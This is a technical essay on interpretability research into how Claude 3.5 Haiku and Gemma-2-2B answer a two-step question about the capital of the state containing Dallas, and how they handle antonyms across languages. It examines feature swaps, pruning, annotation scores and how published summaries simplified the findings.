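The best-known experiment on this prompt replaces the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues first gave the model the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The graph had the same shape, with "California" where "Texas" had been and "say Sacramento" where "say Austin" had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features at a factor of −2 and switched on the "California" features at a factor of 2. The model answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability.

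They repeated this with features from four other prompts:

| Features put in place of "Texas" | Strength | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, from a prompt about Savannah | 2 | Atlanta 78% |
| British Columbia, from a prompt about Vancouver | 8 | Victoria 92% |
| China, from a prompt about Shanghai | 8 | Beijing 66% |
| Byzantine Empire, from a prompt about Thessaloniki | 8 | Constantinople 93% |

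These results are very hard to reconcile with a purely memorised answer. If the model went straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", and the "Texas" features were active but had no effect on the answer, then replacing them should have made no difference. The model is also unlikely to have memorised "Constantinople" as an answer, because the training data probably contained few sentences that called it the capital of the state containing Dallas. The later part of the computation evidently takes a place as input and outputs its capital, regardless of the prompt.

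Places other than US states needed four times the strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into a mechanism that the prompt has set up for a state. Even at the higher strength, Beijing reached only 66%. These results support a general second step, though it may work best on the kind of place the prompt asks about.

### What else pushes towards Austin

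Lindsey and colleagues also found direct positive links from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, and from "Texas" and "say a capital" features to the output, skipping "say Austin". Only the link from "Dallas" counts against the two-step story, because it bypasses Texas. The direct route from "Texas" to the output still passes through the state, so it is as much two-step reasoning as the longer route.

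Biologists call this arrangement, which is common in living cells, a coherent feedforward loop. One element acts on another both directly and through a third, and the two effects have the same sign.

However, a direct link does not prove that the model memorised the answer. "Dallas" might make "Austin" a little more likely in almost any text, because writers often mention the two cities together. A link that looks direct may also stand for several steps that the cross-layer transcoder has merged, as it did with the Copenhagen chain.

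The grouping also affects the size of the shortcut. Suppose part of the link from "Dallas" ends at the feature for landmarks in central Texas. That feature is in "say Austin", so its input from "Dallas" counts as a shortcut. If an analyst had grouped features by context and put this one in "Texas", the same input would have counted as the first of two steps, even though the model's weights were the same.

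Lindsey and colleagues tested the step through Texas in the original model, but they report the direct link only from the graph. Their interventions on this prompt all act on whole groups, so they don't isolate that link. The evidence for the step through Texas is therefore considerably better than the evidence for the direct link.

### What pushes against it

Lindsey and colleagues found a feature near the end of the model that is active when "Austin" is the likely next word and makes that word less likely. They often see such features in late layers and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure of their exact role. They also don't know why these features are so common or why they are prominent only in late layers.

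A similar pattern occurs in GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller language model. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which some of the model's attention heads copied the correct name to the output while others suppressed the word the model was about to predict, apparently to calibrate its confidence.

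This opposition doesn't affect the claim that the model goes through Texas, because a late feature that slightly lowers the probability of "Austin" doesn't change how the model arrived at that answer. But an explanation of why the probability is 98% would have to include the feature, and an analyst who kept only the supporting routes would get that explanation wrong.

### How much a single chain can hide

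Lindsey and colleagues describe the direct link from "Dallas" without saying how strong it is. An invented example shows how links that look minor can add up. It merges "capital" and "say a capital" into one group, makes every link positive, and adds a link from "Dallas" directly to the output. Each number is the share of a node's input that comes from the source named at the top.

| Target | "say Austin" | "Texas" | "Dallas" | "capital" |
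|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| "say Austin" | – | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| "Texas" | – | – | 1.00 | – |

Four routes lead from "Dallas" to the output, and their strengths add up to its influence.

| Route | Calculation | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas → say Austin → output | 1.00 × 0.50 × 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Dallas → Texas → output | 1.00 × 0.20 | 0.20 |
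| Dallas → output | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Dallas → say Austin → output | 0.10 × 0.50 | 0.05 |

"Dallas" contributes 0.65 of the influence on the output, and "capital" contributes the other 0.35. Of the 0.65, 0.45 passes through Texas and 0.20 does not. A diagram with the single chain "Dallas, Texas, Austin" would omit the 0.20, which is 31% of the contribution from "Dallas". Someone looking at the links one at a time could easily miss this, because neither of the two links that bypass Texas supplies more than 15% of its target's input.

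Pruning would not remove the shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin", although it is the weakest link in the example. Its pruning score is 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, or 2.6% of the 1.95 total for all links. At the default threshold of 98%, the program would keep every link. The shortcut would disappear only when someone drew or described a single chain. Something similar happened in the real case. The shortcut is in the graph and in the researchers' text, but the caption of their diagram gives only the chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin, with a note that the graph is simplified.

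Adding a late feature that works against "Austin" changes the shares, because the influence score ignores signs. If the new feature's link to the output is −0.25 and the four supporting links add up to 1, it gets 0.25 out of 1.25, or 20% of the output's input, and every other share shrinks by a fifth. Unless "Dallas" also feeds the new feature, its influence falls from 0.65 to 0.52, even though it pushes towards "Austin" as hard as before. An analyst who quotes a percentage for the shortcut should therefore say whether the total includes opposing links.

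### What the swap can and cannot measure

The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" shows that the "Texas" features can steer the answer. As the invented example shows, this doesn't mean they carry all of the information from "Dallas" to the answer, even though the new answer reached 97%.

Assume for simplicity that a group's activity is proportional to its input, and is zero when the input is zero or negative. If an experimenter sets the "Texas" features to zero, "say Austin" still gets 0.40 from "capital" and 0.10 from "Dallas", so its activity falls by half. The output then gets 0.25 from "say Austin", 0.15 from "Dallas" and 0.15 from "capital", for a total of 0.55, so more than half of the original push towards "Austin" remains.

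With a factor of −2, the contribution of "Texas" to "say Austin" goes from +0.50 to −1.00. This outweighs the other sources, so "say Austin" switches off. At the output, "Texas" now contributes −0.40, and adding 0.15 each from "Dallas" and "capital" gives a total of −0.10. The total no longer favours "Austin", even though the direct contributions from "Dallas" are unchanged.

If "Texas" supplies a fraction T of the input to "say Austin", multiplying its contribution by −2 changes the total input from 1 to 1 − 3T, which is zero or less whenever T is at least one third. A complete shutdown of "say Austin" would therefore look the same whether "Texas" supplied a third of its input or all of it.

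In the real swap with California, "say Austin" fell to 0%. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "Texas" without replacing it, "say Austin" kept 21% of its activity. Something other than the suppressed features was still driving it, possibly "say a capital", the direct link from "Dallas", or information about Texas that the group doesn't include. We can't work out each source's share from the 21%, because the group contains several features with their own thresholds and the intervention covers only some of the layers.

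The strength of the intervention raises the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues say they need negative factors because interventions capture only part of each mechanism. The same explanation covers their need to inject new features at well above typical activity. But a parallel path would also require strong interventions, since setting "Texas" to zero in the example above leaves more than half of the push. Both explanations may be true of the Dallas prompt, and the swap can't distinguish between them.

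Suppressing "Dallas" doesn't help either, since it cuts both the route through Texas and the direct route. A better test would change only one route. Liu and colleagues describe an existing technique for this, called path patching, which replaces the signal along a chosen path with the signal from a different input. For Dallas, an experimenter could replace the direct contribution to "say Austin" with the one from the Oakland prompt and keep "Texas" as it was. If "Austin" stayed at 98%, the short version would have left out very little.

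Even this test might not give a single answer, because the effect of removing one path can depend on which others are still working. With k paths, the others can be present or removed in 2^(k−1) combinations. Liu and colleagues propose a measure that gives each path one signed number, and these numbers add up exactly to the change in the output from a chosen baseline. The measure multiplies the sensitivities along the path and adds up the products as the input moves from the baseline to its actual value. In a small network that they worked through in full, this number equalled the path's average effect over all the combinations.

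They applied the measure to image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina. In one classifier of handwritten digits, a neuron was strongly active on images of a 3 but had little net effect on the score for "3", because its strong paths to that score cancelled out. An analyst who looked only at the net effect would have dismissed the neuron as unimportant. In the Dallas graph, the direct path and the path through Texas both favour "Austin", so crediting the whole effect of "Dallas" to the step through Texas would instead overstate that step's importance.

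### Whether the short version is good enough

The short version still answers the researchers' question of whether the model takes an intermediate step at all. One well-tested example is enough to settle that. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs, meaning concrete evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context. That evidence for the two-step route still holds even though the model also has a second route to "Austin".

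Ameisen and colleagues think a common test of a mechanism's importance, whether the model needs it to produce the output, is too strict. Several mechanisms often cooperate, and each may be worth describing even if the model could manage without it. If two routes were each sufficient for "Austin", both would fail this test, and the analyst would have nothing to report.

The short version was also useful for the experiments because it led to a specific prediction that could have failed, that replacing Texas with California would produce "Sacramento". Adding the shortcut to the story would not have changed this prediction. Lindsey and colleagues note that earlier studies of other models had also found evidence of explicit two-step recall, though not in every case and not as an explanation of all the relevant behaviour. Finding the step in a production model and being able to edit it was an advance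 on those studies, even though the model also uses a shortcut.

The omission matters more for other claims. Suppose someone wants to predict how the model will handle a small town that rarely appears in the same text as its state capital. If the Dallas answer depends heavily on the direct link, success with Dallas is a poor guide. Or suppose an engineer edits the model so that it gives a different capital for Texas. A model that relied entirely on the step through Texas should give the new capital for Dallas as well, but a strong direct link could keep producing "Austin". Both predictions depend on the strength of the direct link, which the swap doesn't measure.

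### How the claim changed in retelling

Lindsey and colleagues say that the shortcut coexists with the two steps, that the diagram simplifies the mechanism considerably, and that the graph describes only the replacement model until experiments confirm it in the original. They also warn that the mechanisms in their case studies almost always involve more than the narrative describes.

Anthropic's summary for the general public, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), was published on the same day. It introduces the example with the same two possibilities, reasoning and memorisation, but gives a different answer. It describes the model as combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response" and doesn't mention the shortcut. This can fairly be read as true, since the experiments rule out an answer from memory alone and a direct link need not be a memorised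 response. But a reader who hasn't seen the paper will naturally take "rather than" to mean that the model doesn't use a shortcut.

The summary warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. This warning applies to every example, so readers can't learn from it that the researchers had already found a second route in this one. Lack of space or a fear of confusing people can't fully explain the omission. Anthropic describes parallel paths at some length in its passage on addition, because they are the surprising part of that result.

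The summary also changes the two steps slightly. According to it, the model activates features representing the fact that Dallas is in Texas and connects them to a separate concept, that the capital of Texas is Austin. None of the six groups in the diagram represents either fact. The graph has a link from "Dallas" to "Texas", and joint links from "Texas" and "say a capital" towards "Austin". The summary presents these links as facts that the model looks up, which makes the process sound more like a person's reasoning than the evidence requires.

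*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a later news item from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, goes further and says that the model "took steps rather than predicting 'Austin' directly". This contradicts the paper if "directly" includes the link from "Dallas" to the "Austin" features. The item presents the swap as verification of its conclusion, but the swap tests only whether the "Texas" features can change the answer. The item does mention that the model reaches "Austin" from "Texas" and "say a capital" together, a detail that Anthropic left out. Its opening says that the model "appeared to" take reasoning steps, but it drops this caution when it discusses Dallas. It ends by crediting the method with revealing whether a model reasons or takes a shortcut, as if a model could not do both.

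## The same Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B: how much the diagram keeps

Anthropic's researchers did not measure how much of Claude's computation their Dallas diagram covers. Such measurements exist for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. Anyone can download the model, so outsiders have repeated the Dallas experiments and annotated the graph themselves.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) measured a probability of 30% for "Austin" in Gemma, against 98% in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two models seem to reach the answer in a similar way, though. In the joint review of attribution graphs by five organisations, Lindsey and colleagues report that Gemma activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, and that other paths run directly from Dallas to Austin. As with Claude, they don't say how strong these direct paths are.

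Swapping the state also works, though less well than in Claude. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and the "California" features by 10 in layers 16 to 21. On a slightly reworded prompt, "Austin" fell from 44% to 9% and "Sacramento" rose to 30%. The same swap in Claude raised "Sacramento" to 97%.

Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, suppressed one group at a time. With the "capital" group suppressed, Gemma answered "Texas", as Claude had. With the "Texas" group suppressed, it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Claude had named no capital in that test, so on this point Gemma fits the two-step story better than Claude, the model the story came from. Lin calls the results strong evidence but not proof.

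### Two annotations, two graphs

The website Neuronpedia features a Dallas graph with a human annotation, which Birardi and Paulo use as a reference point. They count 21 features in five groups. The link that Hanna and colleagues give to this graph lists its contents:

| Group | Nodes | Active on the word |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 5 | "capital" |
| state | 2 | "state" |
| Texas | 6 | "Dallas" |
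| capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | "is" |
| preposition followed by place name | 2 | "is" |
| (no group) | 3 | "is" |

That makes 22 nodes but 21 features, because one feature appears on two words. The annotation has no group for "Dallas" or "say Austin", the two groups that the direct link joined in Claude.

Birardi and Paulo's own graph has 1,182 features, selected to cover 95% of the influence. Their rule-based method, called probe prompting, places 458 of these in eight groups: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "say capital", "say Texas" and "say Austin".

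| | Human annotation | Probe prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 21 | 458 |
| Groups | 5 | 8 |
| Completeness score | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Replacement score | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Transcoders | One per layer | Cross-layer |
| Features available per layer | 16,000 | 98,000 |
| Prompt begins with "Fact:" | Yes | No |

The last three rows show that the two annotations describe different graphs. Neuronpedia lists the human annotation under a set of layer-by-layer transcoders from Google DeepMind. Birardi and Paulo used the larger cross-layer set, for which Neuronpedia gives the figure of 98,000. Layer-by-layer transcoders tend to score lower on replacement even before grouping, as they did on the "telephone" prompt (0.37 against 0.61), so some of the gap between 0.30 and 0.53 may come from the transcoders rather than the annotators.

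Error nodes also limit the scores, since no choice of features can recover what the transcoder missed. In an earlier version of the work, Birardi reported 0.72 for replacement and 0.90 for completeness on the ungrouped cross-layer graph for this prompt. If the newer graph has about the same limit, the eight groups keep roughly three quarters of the highest replacement score any selection could reach. Judging the human annotation the same way would require the ungrouped score of the layer-by-layer graph. If that score were as low as 0.37, 0.30 would be a very good result for 21 features.

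Neither score depends much on how the features are grouped. Birardi's earlier paper tried three groupings of the same features in a Michael Jordan graph, and the scores barely changed. The scores measure which features an annotator included, so a diagram with nonsensical groups could score as well as one with sensible groups.

Including more groups helps. Birardi and Paulo report averages of 0.89 for completeness and 0.69 for replacement over 82 graphs, well above their Dallas figures. Their method typically produces 30 to 50 groups per graph, so the eight Dallas groups are probably a selection too. Even with only eight groups, each box holds 57 features on average, so a reader who can take in the diagram at a glance would need days to check its contents.

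### What a replacement score of 0.30 leaves open

A replacement score of 0.30 means that 70% of the influence passes at some point through an error node or a feature that the annotator left out. Two very different invented graphs produce almost the same pair of scores as the human annotation, so we can't conclude from the scores that a rival route carries 70% of the push towards "Austin".

In one diagram, every node on the route gets 70% of its input from the previous node and 30% from many small sources outside the diagram. Completeness is 0.70. Replacement is 0.70³ = 0.34 for a three-step route and 0.70⁴ = 0.24 for a four-step route, so a mix of both gives about 0.30. A story based on this diagram would be right but would leave out some background at each step.

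In the other, a chain of four features gets all its input from the prompt but supplies only 30% of the output's input. A single omitted feature supplies the remaining 70%. Replacement is again 0.30. For completeness, the output has weight 1 and a share of 0.3, and each feature in the chain has weight 0.3 and a share of 1, which gives

(0.3 + 4 × 0.3) / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 1.5 / 2.2 = 0.68.

Here the story would miss the main cause of the answer. We can't tell the two cases apart from the scores, and because influence ignores signs, we also can't tell whether the missing part favoured "Austin".

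Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas graph with the graph for Oakland and found 119 features that appear in both and fall into the same group each time. These shared features carry 51% of the influence in the Dallas graph, while features that appear only in the Dallas graph carry 22%. Across the US states, the shared features average 53%. Most of the shared features deal with the structure of the sentence or the task, including words like "is" and "of". These are the "boring" but necessary parts that Ameisen and colleagues were content to leave out.

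So a low score on this prompt is at least partly harmless. But the comparison can't rule out that the diagram omits something important, because some shared features, such as those for "capital", are part of the story, and a direct path from Dallas to Austin would be among the features specific to Dallas.

### How probe prompting forms its groups

A feature's activity on a single prompt is often ambiguous. For example, one feature in layer 20 is active on "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt, where it might detect that word or help produce whatever comes next. Probe prompting measures the same feature on other sentences to try to resolve the ambiguity.

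A language model first picks out the main concepts in the prompt and its answer, then writes four or five similarly structured sentences about them. For the Dallas prompt, one sentence names Dallas as a city in Texas, another gives Austin as the capital, and another defines a capital without naming a place. A program then records each feature's activity on every token. The layer-20 feature peaked on "is", "the" and "as" in different sentences. Its activity was 3.6 on the original prompt but reached 63 just before the word "capital", so it is more likely to promote "capital" than to detect "is".

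The program condenses these measurements into what Birardi and Paulo call a cross-prompt activation signature. The signature covers how often the feature peaks on the same token, how many different tokens it peaks on, how widely its activity spreads, and whether the peaks fall on function words (such as "is") or content words (such as "Texas"). The program uses fixed thresholds to assign the feature one of four roles, which determines how the feature is named.

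| Role | Behaviour across the sentences | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same content word | That word |
| Concept | Peaks on several related content words | The word with the highest activity |
| Relationship | Active across much of the text, with no clear peak | The strongest content word plus "related" |
| Say X | Peaks on function words, in the later half of the model | "Say" plus a nearby content word |

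For the "say X" role, the program searches up to seven tokens away for the nearest content word. Finally, it merges features that have the same role and name.

The main advantage of grouping by thresholds rather than by hand is that anyone can trace a feature's placement to a threshold and dispute that threshold. The exact thresholds also matter little. When Birardi and Paulo shifted each of the four main ones by 10%, no shift changed the role of more than 1.5% of the features.

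The sentences matter more. Between the Dallas and Oakland graphs, 29 shared features changed groups, and 15 of those went from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento". Birardi and Paulo count this as correct behaviour, since the answer changed as well. But a feature that is active before both names is hardly specific to Austin and probably belongs with features for saying the name of any capital city. The Dallas sentences name only one capital, so the program could not detect this. The label "say Austin" therefore makes the last step of the story look more specific than it is.

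A similar problem affects concepts that the language model didn't generate. A route through such a concept would have no sentence of its own, and its features would be left out of the diagram or labelled as a different concept.

### Redirecting 49 states to Austin

Birardi and Paulo test their groups with swaps. To change the answer for Oakland to "Austin", they suppress features from the Oakland graph, amplify features from the Dallas graph, and have the model generate ten tokens. They do not freeze attention, so it is harder to object that the method guarantees the results.

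Only the Dallas graph has a human annotation, so the tests kept Dallas as the target, used the other 49 states as starting points, and varied which Dallas features were amplified. The program produced the groups for the starting states in every test, including those that used the human annotation for Dallas.

| Dallas features amplified | States redirected to Austin (of 49) | Average number of features | Their summed influence |
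|---|---|---|---|
| Groups from probe prompting | 40 | 96.5 | 0.067 |
| Human groups | 38 | 4.0 | 0.014 |
| 100 most influential | 6 | 100 | 0.146 |
| 200 most influential | 1 | 200 | 0.197 |
| Human features, labels shuffled | 0 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

The main text describes the last row as a random control, but the appendix explains that this row reuses the human features with their group labels shuffled.

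The human groups did about as well as the machine's, despite their much lower replacement score and an average of only four features per test. Their summed influence was about a tenth of that of the 100 most influential features, which redirected just six states. That ratio is rough because the human annotation comes from a different graph. Still, a group evidently doesn't have to carry most of the influence to be a good way of changing the answer. An engineer who wants to control the model's choice of state may need only a sparse diagram. For the same reason, a successful swap can't show that the diagram accounts for most of the computation.

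The most influential features did badly even though about 90% of the top 21 also belong to the eight groups from probe prompting. In an earlier version of the test, the influential features kept the program's labels, and the researchers could try different subsets of them for each state. The top 21, 100 and 200 features then redirected 63%, 69% and 82% of the states, compared with 6%, 12% and 2% without labels.

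Birardi and Paulo discarded the earlier version as unfair because it let the influence ranking benefit from their labels. That is reasonable for testing the ranking alone. But together the two versions suggest that the labels help mainly by showing which features to leave out, since the unlabelled sets got no choice of subset. Having several attempts isn't enough alone, because the shuffled labels allowed the same choice and never worked. However, shuffling also reduced the chosen features' influence by more than two thirds.

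### How much came from choosing the best attempt

For each pair of states, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations: the features for the city, the state or the capital alone, any two of these, or all three. When a swap still failed, they searched over amplification strengths from 0.1 to 20. They kept the best result.

This succeeded for 72.8% of all 2,450 ordered pairs of states. Using all three sets at a fixed strength succeeded for about 31% of pairs. The best single combination, state plus capital, reached 44%. Choosing the best combination for each pair raised the figure to 70%, and the search over strengths added the last three points.

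The researchers ran the same tests on three other kinds of question. The books prompts ask who wrote the book a character appears in, the products prompts ask who founded the company that makes a product, and the paintings prompts ask for a painter's first name.

| Topic | Pairs | All three sets, fixed strength | Best attempt | Random features, best attempt | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
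| US capitals | 2,450 | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The random sets matched the labelled groups in size and spread over the layers, and they had three draws and the same search over strengths. Luck in the search therefore can't explain why the labelled groups did better. One of these figures is odd, though, because the appendix gives a success rate of 4.6% for single random draws on US capitals, and the best of three draws cannot do worse than that. Even a rate of 4.6% would leave a very wide gap between the random sets and the labelled groups.

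The comparison in the last column matches the influence of the labelled features rather than their number. For paintings, this comparison covers only 56 pairs, and the difference could easily be chance. Birardi and Paulo suggest that paintings did badly partly because first names such as "Claude" have many other associations, and partly because these graphs have the most error nodes.

The 72.8% figure means that for most pairs, the groups contain some set of features that can redirect the answer. It does not measure how often an intervention chosen in advance would work. The 44% figure is a better guide to that, though still somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of seven combinations.

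The definition of success is also generous. The answer counts if one of its main words appears anywhere in the ten tokens, or if the first token is a fragment of one. In a swap from Seurat's *La Grande Jatte* to Monet's *Water Lilies*, the probability of "Claude" never rose above about 6% and "Georges" remained more likely, yet the result counted. Birardi and Paulo call it a hit in name only. They adopted the looser rule because a stricter one had rejected many correct answers that came a token late, and they applied it to the random features too.

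Removing the original answer is far easier than installing a new one. On US capitals, the labelled features removed the original answer in 93% of pairs, and random features did so in 83%. An analyst who suppresses a group and sees the original answer disappear therefore learns little about the group's label, at least when the intervention is this heavy. Lin's results are more informative because Gemma gave the specific wrong answers that the two-step story predicts. It named a state when "capital" was suppressed, and another state's capital when "Texas" was suppressed.

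The results for single sets of features complicate the two-step story. The prompts differ only in the name of the city, so the city must determine which capital the model gives. Yet swapping the city features alone worked for only 8% of pairs, against 24% for the state features and 20% for the capital features. Swapping the state and capital features together worked for 44% of pairs, but adding the city features lowered this to 31%. One possible reason is that the model can still read the original city in the prompt. Whatever the reason, a low success rate for swapping a group doesn't show that the group is unimportant in the normal computation.

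Not every success is evidence for the step through Texas. Amplifying features that promote "Austin" can make the model write "Austin" whether or not it normally identifies the state first. The cleanest test of that step changes only the state features, and it worked for about a quarter of the pairs.

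## Antonyms in three languages: what was left out at each stage

In the Dallas prompt, the central step, "Texas", has its own features, so an analyst can find them in the graph and replace them. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a case in which the graph doesn't show how the central step happens. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The French prompt is *Le contraire de "petit" est*, followed by an opening quotation mark, and the model continues with "grand".

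In this account, the model represents "small" and the request for an antonym with features shared across the three languages. These lead to features for "large", which are also shared. Other features detect the prompt's language from cues such as its quotation marks and steer the model to the right word in that language.

### From the French graph to the short story

Lindsey and colleagues published a summary diagram for each language, a fuller diagram for French and a rawer version of the French graph. The fuller diagram shows the model combining the several tokens of "contraire" into shared features for opposites. It also shows that the model identifies the language from other words as well as the quotation marks.

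The fuller diagram restores a group called "predict size", which the researchers had dropped because its effect was weaker than the other groups'. The name suggests that the group favours words for sizes in general. If so, it supports "grand" but doesn't favour it over "petit". Leaving it out does little harm to the claim that the languages share concepts. The omission matters more to readers who want to know how the model produces a size word, because this group may contribute without the antonym step.

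The graph links "small" features to "large" features, but it doesn't show why a request for an antonym should turn one into the other. Lindsey and colleagues think the "antonym" features act by changing where the model's attention goes, which they call "invisible to our current approach". Their summary diagram shows this step from "antonym" to "large" as a dotted line, although the graph doesn't contain it.

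Each attention layer has several heads. At each position in the text, a head scores the available tokens, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and brings in information from each token in proportion to its weight. The attribution graph holds these weights fixed, so it leaves out how the heads computed them.

This can lead the graph to attribute an effect to one feature when most of it depends on another. Suppose an attention head gives "petit" a weight of 0.8, but would give it only 0.1 without the "antonym" features. If a "small" feature has activation 2 and the rest of its route to "large" has a weight of 1, the link is 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6. Without "antonym", it would be 0.2. Seven eighths of the link depends on "antonym", but the graph attributes all of it to "small". If the "antonym" features had no other important links, pruning could remove them.

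### One label, different members

The evidence that the concepts are shared comes partly from the texts that activate the features, which are in many languages. Lindsey and colleagues also counted how many of the 27 features in the multilingual groups recur across the three prompts. They found 20 that are active on all three, but only 10 that appear in all three pruned graphs. Since a feature has to be active to appear in a graph, the 27 divide as follows:

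| Features in the multilingual groups | Number |
|---|---|
| Active on all three prompts and in all three pruned graphs | 10 |
| Active on all three prompts but missing from at least one pruned graph | 10 |
| Inactive on at least one prompt | 7 |

Boxes with the same label can therefore have different members. For example, three "antonym" features, A, B and C, might all be active in every language, but pruning might keep A and B in the English graph, B and C in the French one, and A and C in the Chinese one. Each diagram would then have an "antonym" box with two members, and any two boxes would share one member, but no feature would appear in all three.

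The example also shows that presence in all three graphs is a strict test. Pruning makes it stricter, since a feature just above the cut-off in French and just below it in Chinese counts as a difference even if its influence hardly changes. The figure of 20 is too lenient, because a feature can be active without affecting the answer, like one of the two "green" features in the lookalike experiment. A more informative figure would be the share of each graph's influence that comes from the common features, which Birardi and Paulo calculated for Dallas and Oakland.

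A broader test by Lindsey and colleagues avoids grouping and pruning. They had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages and each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. As a baseline, they made the same comparison between unrelated paragraphs. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

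This makes it unlikely that the sharing is limited to three short prompts about size, though it again measures activity rather than influence. Harrasse and colleagues found a similar arrangement in models they trained on different mixtures of languages (*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, 2025). Those models used nearly identical representations across languages and separated the languages again in later layers.

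### Why English is hard to draw

The three summary diagrams look alike, but the language features work somewhat differently in English. English is the default output in the sense that the shared "say large" features often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their French and Chinese equivalents. The French and Chinese outputs depend more on features that promote a particular word in a particular language.

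The features that detect an English quotation mark have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the English "say large" features. They mainly suppress other features that would otherwise inhibit the English word. One quotation-mark feature has its strongest negative link to a feature that promotes "large" in Romance languages such as French and inhibits it in other languages, especially English.

Suppressing a feature that suppresses an output raises that output. If the first link has a weight of −0.4 and the second −0.5, the route contributes (−0.4) × (−0.5) = +0.20. An ordinary arrow from "English" to "large" would wrongly suggest that "English" directly promotes "large". Including the feature in between would require a box labelled something like "large in French but not in English", which few readers would understand without an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues used a dotted line here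 too, so a dotted line in these diagrams can mean either an effect on attention or a double suppression.

Pruning can remove such a route before the graph is drawn. One variant of the influence score sets negative weights to zero, so it gives this route no influence even though the route's net effect supports the answer.

This detail matters for a debate about whether language models "think in English". Lindsey and colleagues cite some studies that found shared representations and others that found English to be privileged. Their own results partly support both findings, but someone who remembers only the shared concepts would count the results as evidence for shared representations alone.

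### Editing the parts separately

Lindsey and colleagues tested the story by changing the operation (finding an antonym), the operand ("small") and the language one at a time.

| Part edited | Features suppressed | Features put in their place | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | "antonym" | "synonym" | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Size features on the word for "small" | Heat features from the word "hot" | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
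| Language | Features that track the prompt's language | The same kind of features for another language | The antonym of "small" in the new language |

The "synonym" and "hot" features came from English prompts, yet they produced French answers to the French prompt and Chinese answers to the Chinese one. This is the best evidence for the story, because features taken from English would have had no obvious way to produce the right Chinese word if each language had separate machinery for antonyms.

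The operation edit, however, needed what the researchers describe as an unnatural strength. They set the "synonym" features to six times their activity on the synonym prompt, and the answer began to change at about four times. This threshold was fairly consistent across the languages, which is reassuring, because features that fitted the Chinese computation poorly would probably have needed a higher setting in Chinese than in English.

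The "synonym" features may have needed such a strong push partly because attention was frozen. The study used constrained patching, as Ameisen and colleagues did in the acronym experiments, where they kept the attention patterns as recorded. If the patterns were also fixed here, the "synonym" features couldn't redirect attention and must have changed the answer by some other route, which might well need a stronger push. The experiment would then show that the operation can be edited in the same way in all three languages, but it wouldn't test the dotted line from "antonym" to "large".

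Many features seem to respond simply to the words "small" and "hot". When grouping features for the operand edit, Lindsey and colleagues chose the ones for size and heat because they had the highest influence in the graphs. The box for "small" therefore represents only the aspect of the word that matters most for finding its opposite.

### When the missing step is the whole answer

The antonym story still holds despite the gap in the graph, because the researchers had a good idea of what was missing. The multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War is a harder case, because the gap covers the whole choice between 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph has a route from the tokens after "(B)", a direct path from the letter "B", and a path through features that promote saying "B". Ameisen and colleagues left the last two out of their description.

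Restoring those paths wouldn't help, because they too begin with the letter the model has already selected. A different grouping or a looser pruning threshold wouldn't help either.

In a separate investigation, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial part. They proposed that the model copies the letter "B" to the token "1945", marks that token as correct, and then attends to it when answering. They also suggested that the model might instead tie each letter to its option with a kind of internal tag and attend directly to the letter. They couldn't decide between the two explanations from the graph.

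### Tracing attention

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to these prompts with a method for explaining attention scores. A head computes its score from two vectors, one at the position that is looking for information (the query side) and one at the position it might attend to (the key side). If the query side is a sum of features with activations a_i and directions u_i, and the key side a sum of features with activations b_j and directions v_j, then

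score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W v_j),

where W is a matrix of weights belonging to the head. (The full version has extra terms for constants and for errors.) Every term is the contribution of one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that most raise or lower the score. The drawback is the number of pairs: with 100 active features on each side, a single score has 10,000.

The researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each link. Features in a transcoder graph can be many layers apart, and the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the transcoders with features that describe the residual stream at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer. This solved the problem with heads, but it made the links through the MLPs nonlinear. Those links may be harder to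 interpret, or may hold only for the prompt being studied.

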